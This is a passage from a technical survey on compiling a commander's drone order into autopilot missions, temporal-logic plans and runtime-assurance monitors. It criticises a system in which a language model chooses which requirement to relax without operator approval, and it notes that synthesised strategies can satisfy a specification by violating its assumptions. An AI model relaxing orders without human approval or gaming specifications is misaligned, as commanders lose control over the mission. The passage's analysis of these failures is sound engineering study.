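For the commander's order, the mission planner would choose a search pattern for Area B, and the executive would respond when a truck came into view. The translator's output can go to either of these or to a lower level. Commands at an interface close to the autopilot have a precise meaning but cannot express "photograph any you find". An interface close to the mission planner can accept that clause, but its meaning then depends on how the planner implements it.

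### The order as a waypoint mission

The two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, receive missions through a messaging protocol called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* separates the mission, the geofence and a list of safe landing points into three plans. Each item in a plan is a command with up to seven parameters, such as latitude, longitude and altitude. The commander's order might become:

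```
Mission plan
 0  NAV_TAKEOFF             climb to 60 m
 1  NAV_WAYPOINT            first corner of Area B
 2  DO_SET_CAM_TRIGG_DIST   20 (take a photograph every 20 m)
 3  NAV_WAYPOINT            end of the first search leg
 4  NAV_WAYPOINT            start of the second search leg
    ... further legs ...
12  DO_SET_CAM_TRIGG_DIST   0 (stop taking photographs)
13  NAV_RETURN_TO_LAUNCH

Geofence plan
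 0-3  NAV_FENCE_POLYGON_VERTEX_EXCLUSION   corners of the hospital zone
```

PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* lists the commands that the autopilot accepts, and none of them makes the vehicle wait for a detection. The vehicle therefore photographs everything below it, and somebody has to look for trucks in the pictures afterwards. ArduPilot's *Mission Commands* includes conditional commands, but these only delay an auxiliary action, such as a camera trigger, until some time has passed or the vehicle reaches a given distance or altitude. If the vehicle reaches the next waypoint first, it skips the delayed action.

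The 20-minute deadline is also missing from the mission. An 11-kilometre route would take 1,100 seconds at 10 metres a second, 100 seconds inside the limit. If the vehicle flew at 8 metres a second, for example because of a headwind, the route would take 1,375 seconds, and nothing in the mission would mark this as too long. If an operator pauses the mission while the camera is triggering, PX4 flies back to the previous waypoint and repeats the leg, which adds more time. PX4 can limit flight time, but only through a setting outside the mission. The vehicle turns for home when that limit expires, so somebody would have to set it to 20 minutes minus the longest possible flight back.

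The hospital ban carries over best to autopilot software. PX4 will not start a mission if any item conflicts with the geofence. A checker should also test the path between waypoints, including the curves where PX4 rounds off corners. According to PX4's *Geofence*, the response to a breach may be only a warning, though more commonly the vehicle returns to a safe place. If the fence follows the hospital zone's exact outline, the vehicle has already violated G ¬hospital (never enter the hospital zone) by the time PX4 responds. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* therefore advises making fences significantly larger than the area they protect.

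A fence is also the part of the mission whose meaning is easiest to write as logic, but the two autopilots differ on it. PX4 permits any position that is inside at least one inclusion area and outside every exclusion area. By default, ArduPilot treats crossing the boundary of any inclusion area as a breach, even if the vehicle is still inside another one. With two inclusion areas, the rules are:

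```
PX4:                  (area_1 ∨ area_2) ∧ ¬hospital
ArduPilot's default:  (area_1 ∧ area_2) ∧ ¬hospital
```

If an operator draws two overlapping inclusion areas, one around the launch point and one around Area B, a PX4 drone can fly in both. An ArduPilot drone can fly only in the overlap, unless someone has changed the setting that controls how the areas combine. A proof about the fence therefore holds only for a particular autopilot with particular settings.

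Valid mission items can even remove the protection. ArduPilot accepts a command that turns the fence off, and both autopilots accept one that moves the "home" position. A translator that could write any valid item might cancel the hospital ban or send the vehicle back to the wrong place, so its list of permitted commands should exclude these two. ArduPilot's documentation also warns that a command marked as supported is only "likely (but not guaranteed)" to behave as described, because the descriptions were mostly inferred from the source code.

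### Software that reacts during the mission

Photographing trucks as they appear requires an executive that receives detections. It can be built with ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. ROS 2 programs exchange messages of fixed types, and a long task such as flying to a point reports its progress and then whether it succeeded. The main ROS 2 navigation package runs behaviour trees stored as XML. A tree can check whether a truck is in view and use a timeout node to stop a task after a set time, but it must still leave time for the flight home. ROS 2 does not define "photograph", so the program that performs the task must.

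The two approaches can work together. PX4's *Mode Requirements* covers flight modes that run as ROS 2 programs outside the autopilot. A behaviour tree on a second computer could use such a mode to send the drone towards a truck while PX4 keeps the drone stable.

MOOS-IvP, open-source software for marine vehicles, works differently. Several behaviours run at once, such as following a search pattern and avoiding other vessels. Each behaviour scores the available combinations of heading and speed, and a solver picks the combination with the highest weighted total:

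maximise w₁f₁(heading, speed) + w₂f₂(heading, speed) + … + wₙfₙ(heading, speed)

Here each f is one behaviour's score and each w is its weight. Suppose a robot boat is searching next to a forbidden zone, and the search behaviour has a weight of 1:

| Heading | Search score | Avoidance score | Total if avoidance has weight 2 | Total if avoidance has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090°, clipping the zone | 100 | 40 | 180 | 116 |
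| 120°, clear of the zone | 70 | 100 | 270 | 110 |

The boat turns away from the zone when avoidance has the higher weight but clips it when avoidance has the lower one. In a weighted total, unlike a robustness score in signal temporal logic, progress on the search can make up for entering the zone. MOOS-IvP is more expressive than a waypoint list because its behaviours can have starting conditions and time limits. But a compiler that turned G ¬hospital into an avoidance behaviour would also have to show that no combination of other scores could outweigh that behaviour.

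### Military interface standards

Armed forces want one control system to work with vehicles from many makers. For the US Navy, engineers initially had to develop a specific solution for each combination of vehicle, payload, mission and control system (Wilhelm, 2023, *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*).

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) grew out of a Pentagon working group on ground robots that began in 1997. The engineering body SAE has governed it since 2004. Its messages set waypoints and speeds, operate sensors and report status. JAUS defines the permitted order of messages as state machines, which software can check. However, these state machines describe the exchange between two programs, not the vehicle's route.

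NATO's STANAG 4586 connects ground stations to uncrewed aircraft. A vehicle-specific module converts its standard messages into each aircraft's own commands. The messages cover cameras, radar, communications relays and "stores", which include weapons. The standard defines five levels of interoperability, from receiving an aircraft's data indirectly to full control, including launch and landing. A waypoint message can include an arrival time, so the standard could carry the commander's deadline as a time at the launch point. Other software would still have to decide what to do if the aircraft was running late. A standards catalogue lists the edition from NATO (2017) as current, but in 2021 NATO replaced the volume that defined the standard's interfaces with AEP-97.

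The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) covers software on board surface and underwater vehicles. It defines services such as following waypoints, sailing a racetrack pattern, keeping station and taking a still image. Wilhelm stresses that UMAA is not "plug and play", because making the services work together takes further engineering. According to RTI, which sells messaging software for UMAA, the latest version is 6.0, which has about 600 data types and 40 components, nine of them public. NATO has a separate standard for uncrewed maritime systems, STANAG 4817. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025) presents it as the last part of the alliance's arrangements for commanding these systems.

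The US Air Force's Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) works at the level of whole missions. It began as a standard for uncrewed aircraft, according to AFRL's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*, and now also covers land, sea, space and cyberspace. Version 2.5 came out on 22 January 2026. The US Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) includes an XML schema that fixes the structure of every message and documents on how programs should exchange them. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* explains that each programme adopts only the messages it needs, so two systems that use UCI may not accept the same order.

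A related standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), separates the software that makes mission decisions from the aircraft. The Air Force is using it for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports semi-autonomous flights of two aircraft types with mission software from two suppliers. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes another flight in which an Anduril aircraft switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-air. Engineers can update the mission software without changing the aircraft's safety-critical flight software.

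A-GRA would give a translator-only design a clear place to connect. On one test flight, an operator on the ground sent commands to the mission software for more than four hours, and a translator could supply similar commands. But the architecture does not determine what is inside the mission software, so a supplier could use either a conventional planner or a neural network that chooses the manoeuvres, with the same interface.

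### Orders written as data

Battle management languages come closest to the way commanders speak. Researchers first developed them so that commanders could give orders to simulated units without someone retyping each one, and later extended the idea to robots. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published its Coalition Battle Management Language in 2014 and the successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM also describes a simulation's starting situation.

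These languages build an order from tasks that specify who is to do what, where, when and why. The commander's order could become a task for one drone to reconnoitre Area B within 20 minutes to locate trucks. A later task can start when an earlier one ends. Software can check that each field has a permitted value. However, military doctrine defines "reconnoitre", and each receiving system has its own program for carrying it out, so two simulations could accept the same C2SIM order and search different amounts of ground.

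The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, allows both styles. The school's *group MissionSpecification* lets a mission be either a script of commands for an air, ground, surface or underwater vehicle, or an agenda of goals. A related ontology from the school, a machine-readable set of definitions, links vehicles to the goals they are physically able to achieve. Software could use it to reject an order to take photographs if the vehicle had no camera. The definition covers the ability to meet a goal, "not actual achievement".

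| Interface | What its messages carry | Conditions and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| MAVLink missions | Waypoints, camera commands, fences | Delays to auxiliary actions on ArduPilot; no mission deadline |
| ROS 2 with a behaviour tree | Calls to the robot's skills, and their results | Conditions on any data the robot has; timeouts |
| MOOS-IvP | Weighted behaviours | Starting conditions and durations |
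| JAUS and UMAA | Movement and sensor commands, status reports | Mostly in the software that sends the commands |
| STANAG 4586 | Routes, payload commands, status reports | Arrival times at waypoints |
| UCI | Mission-level commands and reports | Depends on the messages that a programme adopts |
| C2SIM | Tasks and reports | Order of tasks; start and end times |

### From a formula to a task list

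Research on temporal logic usually assumes that the same team supplies both the specification and the planner. LTLMoP, for example, produces a controller that chooses each move based on sensor readings. Ping and colleagues' optimiser produces a trajectory with a time for every point. A MAVLink mission cannot fully represent either the controller or the trajectory because it has no branches that depend on detections and no times at its waypoints.

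Engineers can bridge this gap by computing the whole plan before launch and reducing it to waypoints. This is enough for a search whose route does not depend on what the vehicle finds, and the planner can check the deadline before it discards the times. Engineers can keep the truck clause by running the controller on a second computer, which sends the autopilot one command at a time. The vehicle then depends on that computer and its connection throughout the flight. Engineers can also compile the specification into a behaviour tree that the vehicle's own executive can run.

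Each option adds a program, and a proof about the formula would not reveal that program's mistakes. The program has to preserve the order of tasks, link "Area B" to the right coordinates, and allow for how the receiving autopilot interprets each command. Adapters between standards carry the same risk. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* presents one that connects UMAA to small vessels with open-source controllers. Such an adapter can pass on a waypoint but not a condition that the receiving controller has no command for.

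Uploading a mission can change it. MAVLink requires a vehicle to accept a new plan completely before discarding the old one. ArduPilot does not follow this rule, so an interrupted upload can leave a mixture of the old and new missions. ArduPilot can also accept an item that the vehicle type does not support and then skip it in flight, and it rounds some numbers. A ground station should therefore download the stored mission and check it against the specification, with an allowance for rounding. Checking only the version that the planner sent would miss a fault introduced by the upload, such as the loss of the last search leg.

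### A language model that writes to a robot standard

Zuzuárregui and Carpin published a test of a language model writing plans to one of these standards, IEEE 1872.1-2024, which covers how robot tasks are represented. A high-level plan under this standard lists the tasks but not how a particular robot performs them. In their farm system, a schema defines the available actions.

One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission in XML, and a second writes a temporal-logic formula from the same request without access to the first copy's output. Their task counts must match. A program then generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. The model checker SPIN then tests the mission against the formula. An error at any stage goes back to one of the Claude models, with up to 10 retries in total. The second model acts as a translator, but the first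 writes the mission itself, so this is not a translator-only design.

The researchers tried 14 requests five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Two vaguely worded requests accounted for six of the seven failures. The checks raised 16 conflicts, and the system resolved 10. All 20 attempts at farmers' requests succeeded, but the researchers had chosen those four requests from about 50 because they suited the robot's abilities. They evaluated the high-level plans and ran them in simulation, so the results do not cover performance in a field.

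The proof applies only if two converters are correct. One turns the XML into the behaviour tree the robot runs, and the other turns it into the model SPIN checks. If they handle a failed task differently, SPIN will verify a different mission from the one the robot carries out.

The formula can also leave out an important fact. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of long beans in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The language model was given those dimensions, but the request still passed in all five attempts because the formula covered the sequence of actions and not the edge of the field. A much simpler check that compared the planned row with a geofence around the field would have caught the mistake.

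## How is a plan computed from a specification, and what is proved about it?

Planning software can turn a temporal-logic specification into a mission in three main ways. It can search a map for a path that satisfies the formula, compute a strategy that works whatever the surroundings do, or solve a set of equations and inequalities for a timed trajectory. Each method proves something about a different model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

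### Searching a map for a path

A path search suits orders that depend only on where the vehicle goes. One part of the commander's order is to visit Area B, stay out of the hospital zone and come back:

¬hospital U (area_B ∧ (¬hospital U home))

The software divides the map into cells, and the vehicle can move up, down, left or right:

```
1            2             3
4            5             6
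7 launch     8 hospital    9 Area B
```

It also converts the formula into an automaton that keeps track of progress:

| Progress so far | On entering Area B | On entering the launch point | On entering the hospital zone | On entering any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Area B not visited | Change to 1 | Stay at 0 | Reject | Stay at 0 |
| 1: Area B visited, not home | Stay at 1 | Done | Reject | Stay at 1 |

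The planner combines the map and the automaton into pairs. The pair (5, 0) means that the vehicle is in cell 5 and has not yet visited Area B. The planner starts at (7, 0) and works outwards one move at a time, dropping any move that the automaton rejects:

| Moves | New pairs reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | (7, 0) |
| 1 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0), (5, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0), (6, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 0), (9, 1) |
| 5 | (6, 1) |
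| 6 | (3, 1), (5, 1) |
| 7 | (2, 1), (4, 1) |
| 8 | (1, 1), (7, done) |

Tracing back from the last pair gives the route 7–4–5–6–9–6–5–4–7. The vehicle passes through cell 5 twice, and a search over cells alone would treat the second visit as redundant. No shorter route exists, because the planner would have found it earlier. If each cell is 500 metres wide and the vehicle flies at 10 metres a second, flying this route takes 400 of the 1,200 seconds and leaves 800 for searching Area B.

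If the hospital zone also covered cell 6, the planner would find no new pairs after the sixth. This would prove that no route exists on this grid. A finer grid might still have one, because the software has to forbid a whole cell even if the zone covers only a corner of it.

The number of pairs is at most the number of cells times the number of progress states, so planning can take a lot of computation when an order requires tracking many combinations of completed tasks. If Area B consisted of 20 cells that the vehicle could visit in any order, the automaton would need 2²⁰ progress states, or about a million, to track which cells the vehicle had visited. A system can avoid this by treating the whole search as one action and giving it to a separate program that flies search patterns.

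A path on a grid must also be turned into motions the vehicle can perform. Quartey notes that the planner may have to change its sequence of actions when no physically possible motion connects them. His robot system, LIMP, links actions to motions by labelling positions on a detailed map according to whether moving there would advance the order, violate it or leave progress unchanged. An ordinary motion planner can then look for a path that avoids the violating positions.

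### Planning against the surroundings

The grid search works because only the vehicle moves. It can't handle "photograph any you find", since nobody knows before launch when a truck will appear. Reactive synthesis produces a strategy instead of a path. The strategy specifies what the vehicle does next for every combination of its state and what it senses.

The software treats everything outside the vehicle's control as an opponent, usually called the environment. *INPROVF* (2025) describes the procedure for GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions and goals. The step-by-step rules in the specification determine which moves the vehicle and the environment may make, and the recurring goals determine who wins. The software computes the states from which the vehicle can win, then extracts a strategy from them.

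For a simple goal, it finds the winning states by working backwards:

```
W₀    = states in which the vehicle has reached its goal
Wₙ₊₁  = Wₙ, plus every state where, whatever the environment does next,
        the vehicle has a permitted move into Wₙ
```

Suppose another aircraft can occupy cell 6 on the grid whenever the vehicle is not in it. The goal is Area B, so W₀ contains cell 9. The calculation adds cell 6 next, because a vehicle already there can always move to cell 9. It never adds cell 5, because the other aircraft can block the way. The calculation stops before it reaches the launch point, so no strategy can guarantee that the vehicle gets to Area B. The software can then produce a counterstrategy, which shows how the environment can always prevent success, in this case by keeping cell 6 occupied.

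An engineer can add the assumption GF ¬occupied_6, which means that cell 6 becomes clear again and again. The vehicle can then win by waiting in cell 5. But the assumption sets no time limit, so the vehicle could wait for hours without invalidating the proof. To guarantee the commander's 20-minute deadline, the engineer would need a stronger assumption, such as that the cell always clears within two minutes. The photo clause also needs an assumption, perhaps that a truck stays in view long enough for the camera to photograph it.

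The proof shows only that the vehicle meets its goals if the assumptions hold. A strategy can therefore satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. If the other aircraft could leave cell 6 only by passing the vehicle, the vehicle could block it there forever and never have to visit Area B. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. The paper avoids them by requiring a strategy that always leaves the environment able to meet its assumptions.

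Assumptions can also fail for reasons unrelated to the vehicle's actions. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) gives the example of an obstacle in an aisle that the specification had assumed would be clear. Earlier methods relied on the user to supply a new assumption, such as that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle. The paper's method instead suggests new robot skills that would make the task possible again. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes software that weakens the assumptions to match what happened and then looks for goals that the robot can still guarantee. The resulting proof is valid, but it may cover a weaker mission than the one the commander ordered.

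### Solving for a timed trajectory

For an order in signal temporal logic (STL), the planner solves an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration at each time step. In Ping and colleagues' drone planner, these equations link one step to the next, where Δt is the length of a step:

```
position(k+1) = position(k) + Δt · velocity(k) + ½ · Δt² · acceleration(k)
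velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + Δt · acceleration(k)
```

Limits on speed and acceleration complete the model of the vehicle. The specification adds a variable z for each part of the formula at each step. If z is 1, that part must hold at that step, and if z is 0, it need not. With μ for a predicate's margin and M for a very large number, the main constraints are:

```
Predicate:     μ(k) + (1 − z(k)) · M  ≥  γ
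Always:        z_always      ≤  z(k),  for every step k in the window
Eventually:    z_eventually  ≤  sum of z(k) over the window
Whole order:   z_order = 1  and  γ ≥ 0
```

Suppose "home" requires the vehicle to be no more than 5 metres east of the launch point, so μ is 5 minus its distance east. When z is 1, the vehicle must be at least γ metres inside that limit. When z is 0, the large M makes the constraint true wherever the vehicle is. "Eventually home" requires at least one z to be 1, and the solver chooses when.

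Prohibitions need more variables. To stay outside a rectangular hospital zone, the vehicle must be north, south, east or west of it, which takes four yes-or-no variables at each step. Over 20 minutes at one step a second, one zone takes 4,804 variables.

The solver looks for a trajectory with a large margin γ and little control effort. If every predicate is a distance in metres and γ is 8, the drone can be up to 8 metres from its planned position at each step and still satisfy the order at those steps. Engineers can compare this distance with the autopilot's tracking error in test flights.

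The constraints apply only at the time steps, so a trajectory can violate the formula between them. In *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, Malik (2026) found that the optimiser finished 30 of 54 runs, and in 26 of those 30 the trajectory violated the formula between steps. In one example, a robot had to stay beyond a line at 25 metres. At one step it was on the line, drifting back at 0.1 metres per second while accelerating forwards at 1 metre per second squared. A tenth of a second later, its position was 25 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 24.995 metres.

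Five millimetres would rarely matter to a drone, but the gap grows with the time step. Ping and colleagues' simulations use one-second steps and a top speed of 5 metres a second. At that speed, a drone could cut about 2.5 metres inside the corner of a no-fly zone between two steps, even though it was outside the zone at both. An engineer can enlarge the zones before planning, or have a separate program score the finished trajectory at much finer steps.

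### A complete system

Ping and colleagues combined this planner with a small translator, a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from the NL2TL dataset. For each pair, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written an explanation identifying the predicates, time limits and operators. After the translator had learned to imitate these examples, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for valid grammar, setting out its reasoning and producing formulas that resembled the reference.

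On 4,000 held-out sentences, 98.0 percent of the small model's formulas exactly matched the reference after the researchers standardised the notation. The model scored 93.3 percent when trained without the explanations and 45.2 percent without any special training. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 94.8 percent.

Exact matching is strict, but the test was easier in other ways. The training and test sets both contained lifted sentences from the same dataset, so the score doesn't measure grounding. The reward for resembling the reference formula is also a weak guide to meaning, because replacing "always" with "eventually" changes what a formula means but can change only one symbol.

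The researchers simulated three tasks in a 100-metre square. In the first, the drone had to visit either of two intermediate targets on its way to a goal. In the second, it could pass through a restricted corridor only after visiting an authorisation area. The third had an impossible deadline, which the system extended. The planner found a trajectory for each of the three final specifications, but one example of each task isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

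For the rescue flight, the researchers used a DJI Matrice 300 with precise satellite positioning and a device for locating 4G and 5G signals. The drone finished its patrol in time and reported a victim in one area. The specification covered only the drone's position, so the planner's guarantee would have been the same if the drone had missed the victim. The researchers describe no repair in flight, so the evidence for repair comes from one simulated order.

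### When an order is impossible

In that simulation, the drone could not get around an obstacle in time to meet its 20-second deadline. The system repaired the specification in four steps:

1. The solver found a small set of constraints that could not all hold together, but could if any one of them were removed. The system traced these back to the part of the formula that they came from, which was the deadline.
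2. The language model received the original order, the formula and a description of the conflict. It had to choose between relaxing the timing and relaxing the predicate, for example by accepting a position near the goal. It chose timing.
3. The solver calculated how much extra time was needed, with a penalty for each unit of relaxation.
4. The system wrote a new formula with a 30-second deadline, and the planner solved it without any further relaxation.

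Ping and colleagues argue that a language model can help here because the smallest numerical change may not be the one the operator prefers. For example, a solver might shift the goal slightly when the operator would rather wait.

The rule that the model can never relax obstacle or no-fly constraints protects only what somebody has labelled as safety-critical. "Be back within 20 minutes" and "photograph any you find" would probably both count as task goals. The model would then choose between a late return and an incomplete search, and the described procedure has no step at which the operator approves the change. A translator-only design is meant to prevent the model from making that kind of choice.

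Automatic repair can also hide a translation error. If the translator writes "Area D" instead of "Area B", and Area D is too far to reach by the deadline, the planner will find no valid plan. Automatically extending the deadline would then send the vehicle to the wrong place, with a valid proof that the plan satisfies the specification. Reporting the conflict to the commander instead would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

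Removing the language model doesn't solve the problem, because a purely numerical repair also determines which requirements change. Malik tested the established diagnosis and repair procedure that Ping and colleagues build on. The order was to reach a region within two seconds and stay there for eight. The procedure moved the deadline but also cut the stay to 6.2 seconds. Malik's method kept the full eight seconds but extended the deadline to 16.6 seconds, although a 3.75-second deadline was physically feasible. Either change might be unacceptable to the person who gave the order.

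The software could instead calculate both options, such as returning after 24 minutes or searching three-quarters of Area B, and let the commander choose. The language model could describe the options in plain English without selecting one.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this. A language model translates the order into an STL formula, and a filter tests the formula before any planning. The filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and". For each part, it calculates the set of all starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy that part despite disturbances such as wind. If the vehicle's actual starting state is missing from any of these sets, the filter rejects the order and identifies the part responsible. The language model then explains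 the problem and suggests a change, but the operator has to give a new order.

In one test, a simulated school bus had to reach three stops within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30, but one stop was accessible only through a school zone that was closed until 9:00. The researchers used three language models to write the specification and judge whether the mission was possible. ChatGPT-4o's answer was yes, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 were inconclusive. The filter rejected all three specifications. These models are now old, and newer ones might detect the closure. The filter calculates its answer without relying on a model's judgement, but it still depends on the translation, and could have accepted the order if a model had left the school zone out of its formula.

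The filter can wrongly accept or wrongly reject an order. It checks each part separately, so it can accept an order whose parts are possible individually but not together. For example, a vehicle might reach either of two distant areas within 20 minutes, but not both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the planner that runs afterwards should find such conflicts.

The filter can also reject an order that is possible, because some of its rewrites make the formula stricter. For example, it can replace "stay out of this area until you reach the goal" with "stay out of this area for the whole mission, and reach the goal". If the only way home crosses that area, the stricter version is impossible even though the original is not.

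The rewriting also speeds up planning. For one 30-second mission, it cut the planner's time from 286 to 41 seconds. In another test, averaged over 100 runs, using only the rule that preserves the formula's exact meaning cut the time from 54 to 24 seconds. The stricter rules were slightly slower, at 25 and 29 seconds, so a planner may get most of the benefit without changing the meaning. The researchers also flew the resulting routes with a palm-sized Crazyflie drone in a room with a motion-capture system.

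### Long missions and many vehicles

These planning times are a problem for the commander's order, which covers a 20-minute mission. Malik ran the standard optimisation procedure, including diagnosis and repair, on missions of 10 to 1,000 seconds, allowing two minutes of computing time for each. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it finished the 10-second mission in 3.4 seconds and the 50-second mission in 40 seconds, but did not finish any longer missions. With steps of 0.5 seconds, it finished the 500-second mission but not the 1,000-second one. Planning without repair is quicker, but a planner would probably still have to divide a 20-minute mission into legs.

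Malik's alternative avoids time steps by turning the formula into a condition on the vehicle's starting state. It completes the check and any repair in about a quarter of a millisecond, however long the mission lasts. Across 1,000 simulated starting states, it never accepted an impossible mission, but it rejected about 44 percent of the possible ones. It could therefore approve easy orders immediately and leave the rest to a slower planner. It currently handles only simple linear models of motion.

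Adding vehicles makes planning harder still, because the planner has to keep every pair apart. Five vehicles form 10 pairs, and 32 form 496. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) states that optimisation accounting for collisions does not scale past five vehicles. A version that planned jointly for a whole team worked with eight vehicles but ran out of time with more.

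Their own planner uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into trajectories, and steers it towards plans with a high STL score. It takes about a second, and at least 84 percent of simulated runs with 32 vehicles succeeded. Ordinary code calculates each plan's exact score, so the check works even if the neural network makes mistakes. But if no plan passes after 40 attempts, the software returns the best one it has found, which a system that promised verified plans would have to reject.

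The check also covers only the plan. During execution, a separate controller makes vehicles slow down or turn aside to avoid each other, and Eappen and colleagues allow the plan to take longer when this happens. With 32 vehicles, the average vehicle took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as one operating alone. A 20-minute deadline in the specification would therefore not guarantee a return within 20 minutes. The safety rate fell from 95 percent with 32 vehicles to 42 percent with 128 vehicles on a larger map.

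Planning at two levels can handle larger groups. *HULK* (Luo, Li and Guo, 2026) uses an automaton to work out which tasks must come before others. It then assigns the next few tasks to teams, and each team divides up the details as it discovers them. In a simulation with 150 robots and 1,319 subtasks, planning took about two seconds on average and 6.2 seconds at most. When each robot had a 10 percent chance of failing, 97 percent of runs still succeeded. With 80 robots, a single optimisation for all robots and tasks took 100 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the two-level method.

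The simulated robots could move in any direction without having to accelerate, and Luo and colleagues leave constraints on motion to future work. Their result therefore concerns the order and assignment of tasks, and each vehicle would still need a planner that accounts for how it flies.

Other methods reduce the problem differently. *Swarm-STL* (2025) plans for swarms, and its computing time stays manageable as vehicles are added, provided the number of swarms is fixed. *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization* (Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, 2026) adjusts one vehicle's plan at a time and gradually increases the penalty for violating the formula.

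### What the proof covers

A proof about a plan has the same basic form whichever method produces it:

Every run of the model that starts in the assumed state, follows the plan and meets the environment assumptions satisfies the formula.

The methods differ in what they put into the model and what they conclude:

| Method | What it proves | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton search | The path satisfies the formula; if the search finds none, no path on the grid does | Each move ends in the intended cell; the map is correct and does not change |
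| Reactive synthesis | The strategy satisfies the formula against every permitted behaviour of the environment | The map, the results of the vehicle's actions and the environment assumptions |
| STL optimisation | The trajectory satisfies the formula at each time step | The starting position, the equations of motion, the map, and an autopilot that stays within the margin |
| Choi and colleagues' filter | The vehicle could satisfy each part of the formula separately | The equations of motion, the limits on disturbances and the map |

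A report that an order is impossible depends just as much on the model. If the model understates the vehicle's top speed, the planner may reject an order that the vehicle could complete.

For the commander's order, the map includes the outlines of Area B and the hospital zone. If the hospital has opened a helipad outside the zone since the zone was drawn, the vehicle can fly over the helipad without invalidating the proof. The proof also assumes that each predicate is accurate, so "searched" counts as true whenever the search program reports that it has finished.

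Engineers can test some of these premises before launch by comparing the map with a recent survey and measuring in trial flights how far the vehicle strays from its planned trajectory. They cannot test in advance whether another aircraft will clear cell 6 within two minutes. The vehicle's software can only monitor that assumption during the flight, and the proof does not specify what the vehicle should do if the assumption fails.

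## What keeps the vehicle within limits when the proof's assumptions fail?

Runtime assurance protects a vehicle during the mission when an assumption behind the proof, such as a limit on the wind, fails. A trusted monitor repeatedly compares the vehicle's measured state with its limits and switches to a simple fallback before the vehicle breaks one.

### The Simplex arrangement

One common form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to work by Sha in 2001. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts around the vehicle itself:

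- The primary controller flies the mission. It may be too complicated for anyone to verify fully.
- The backup controller continuously computes a safe response, such as braking to a hover.
- The boundary monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a limit.
- The decision logic passes on the primary controller's command or replaces it with the backup's.

Engineers can focus their verification on the last three parts. This work doesn't get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

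The standards body ASTM International covers this approach for aircraft in F3269. The active version is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. The standard also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first version was based on Simplex, and the second also allows filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

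### When to switch

For a drone flying straight at the hospital zone, the monitor can work out the switching point from the stopping distance:

```
switch when   distance ≤ speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)
```

A drone flying towards the zone at 15 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the zone, braking can't keep it out.

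The calculation depends on accurate figures. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 45 metres would let it travel 19 metres into the zone. Engineers who know only that braking lies between 2 and 3 metres per second squared can use reachable states instead. The monitor computes every position the drone might reach during the fallback and switches before any of them lies in the zone. On a calm day, this keeps the drone out of 19 metres of airspace that it could have used safely.

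For more complicated vehicles, Hobbs and colleagues describe a test by simulation, which the monitor repeats at every step:

1. It predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the vehicle.
2. It simulates the fallback from that point.
3. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain, it passes on the command. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

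A quadrotor's fallback path can end in a hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft's needs to end in a clear circle the aircraft can fly. If the backup controller later fails to find a new path, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed its check. Even an unverified neural network can therefore propose the fallback paths, as long as trusted software checks them.

A deadline also has a switching point. If the drone is 4 kilometres from the launch point and can make only 8 metres a second against the wind, it needs 500 seconds to get home. It must therefore turn back by 700 seconds to meet the commander's 20-minute limit, even if it hasn't finished searching Area B. A monitor can also time assumptions in the proof. For example, if the proof assumes that another aircraft will clear a cell within two minutes, the monitor can start the fallback when that time is up and the cell is still occupied.

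### Control barrier functions

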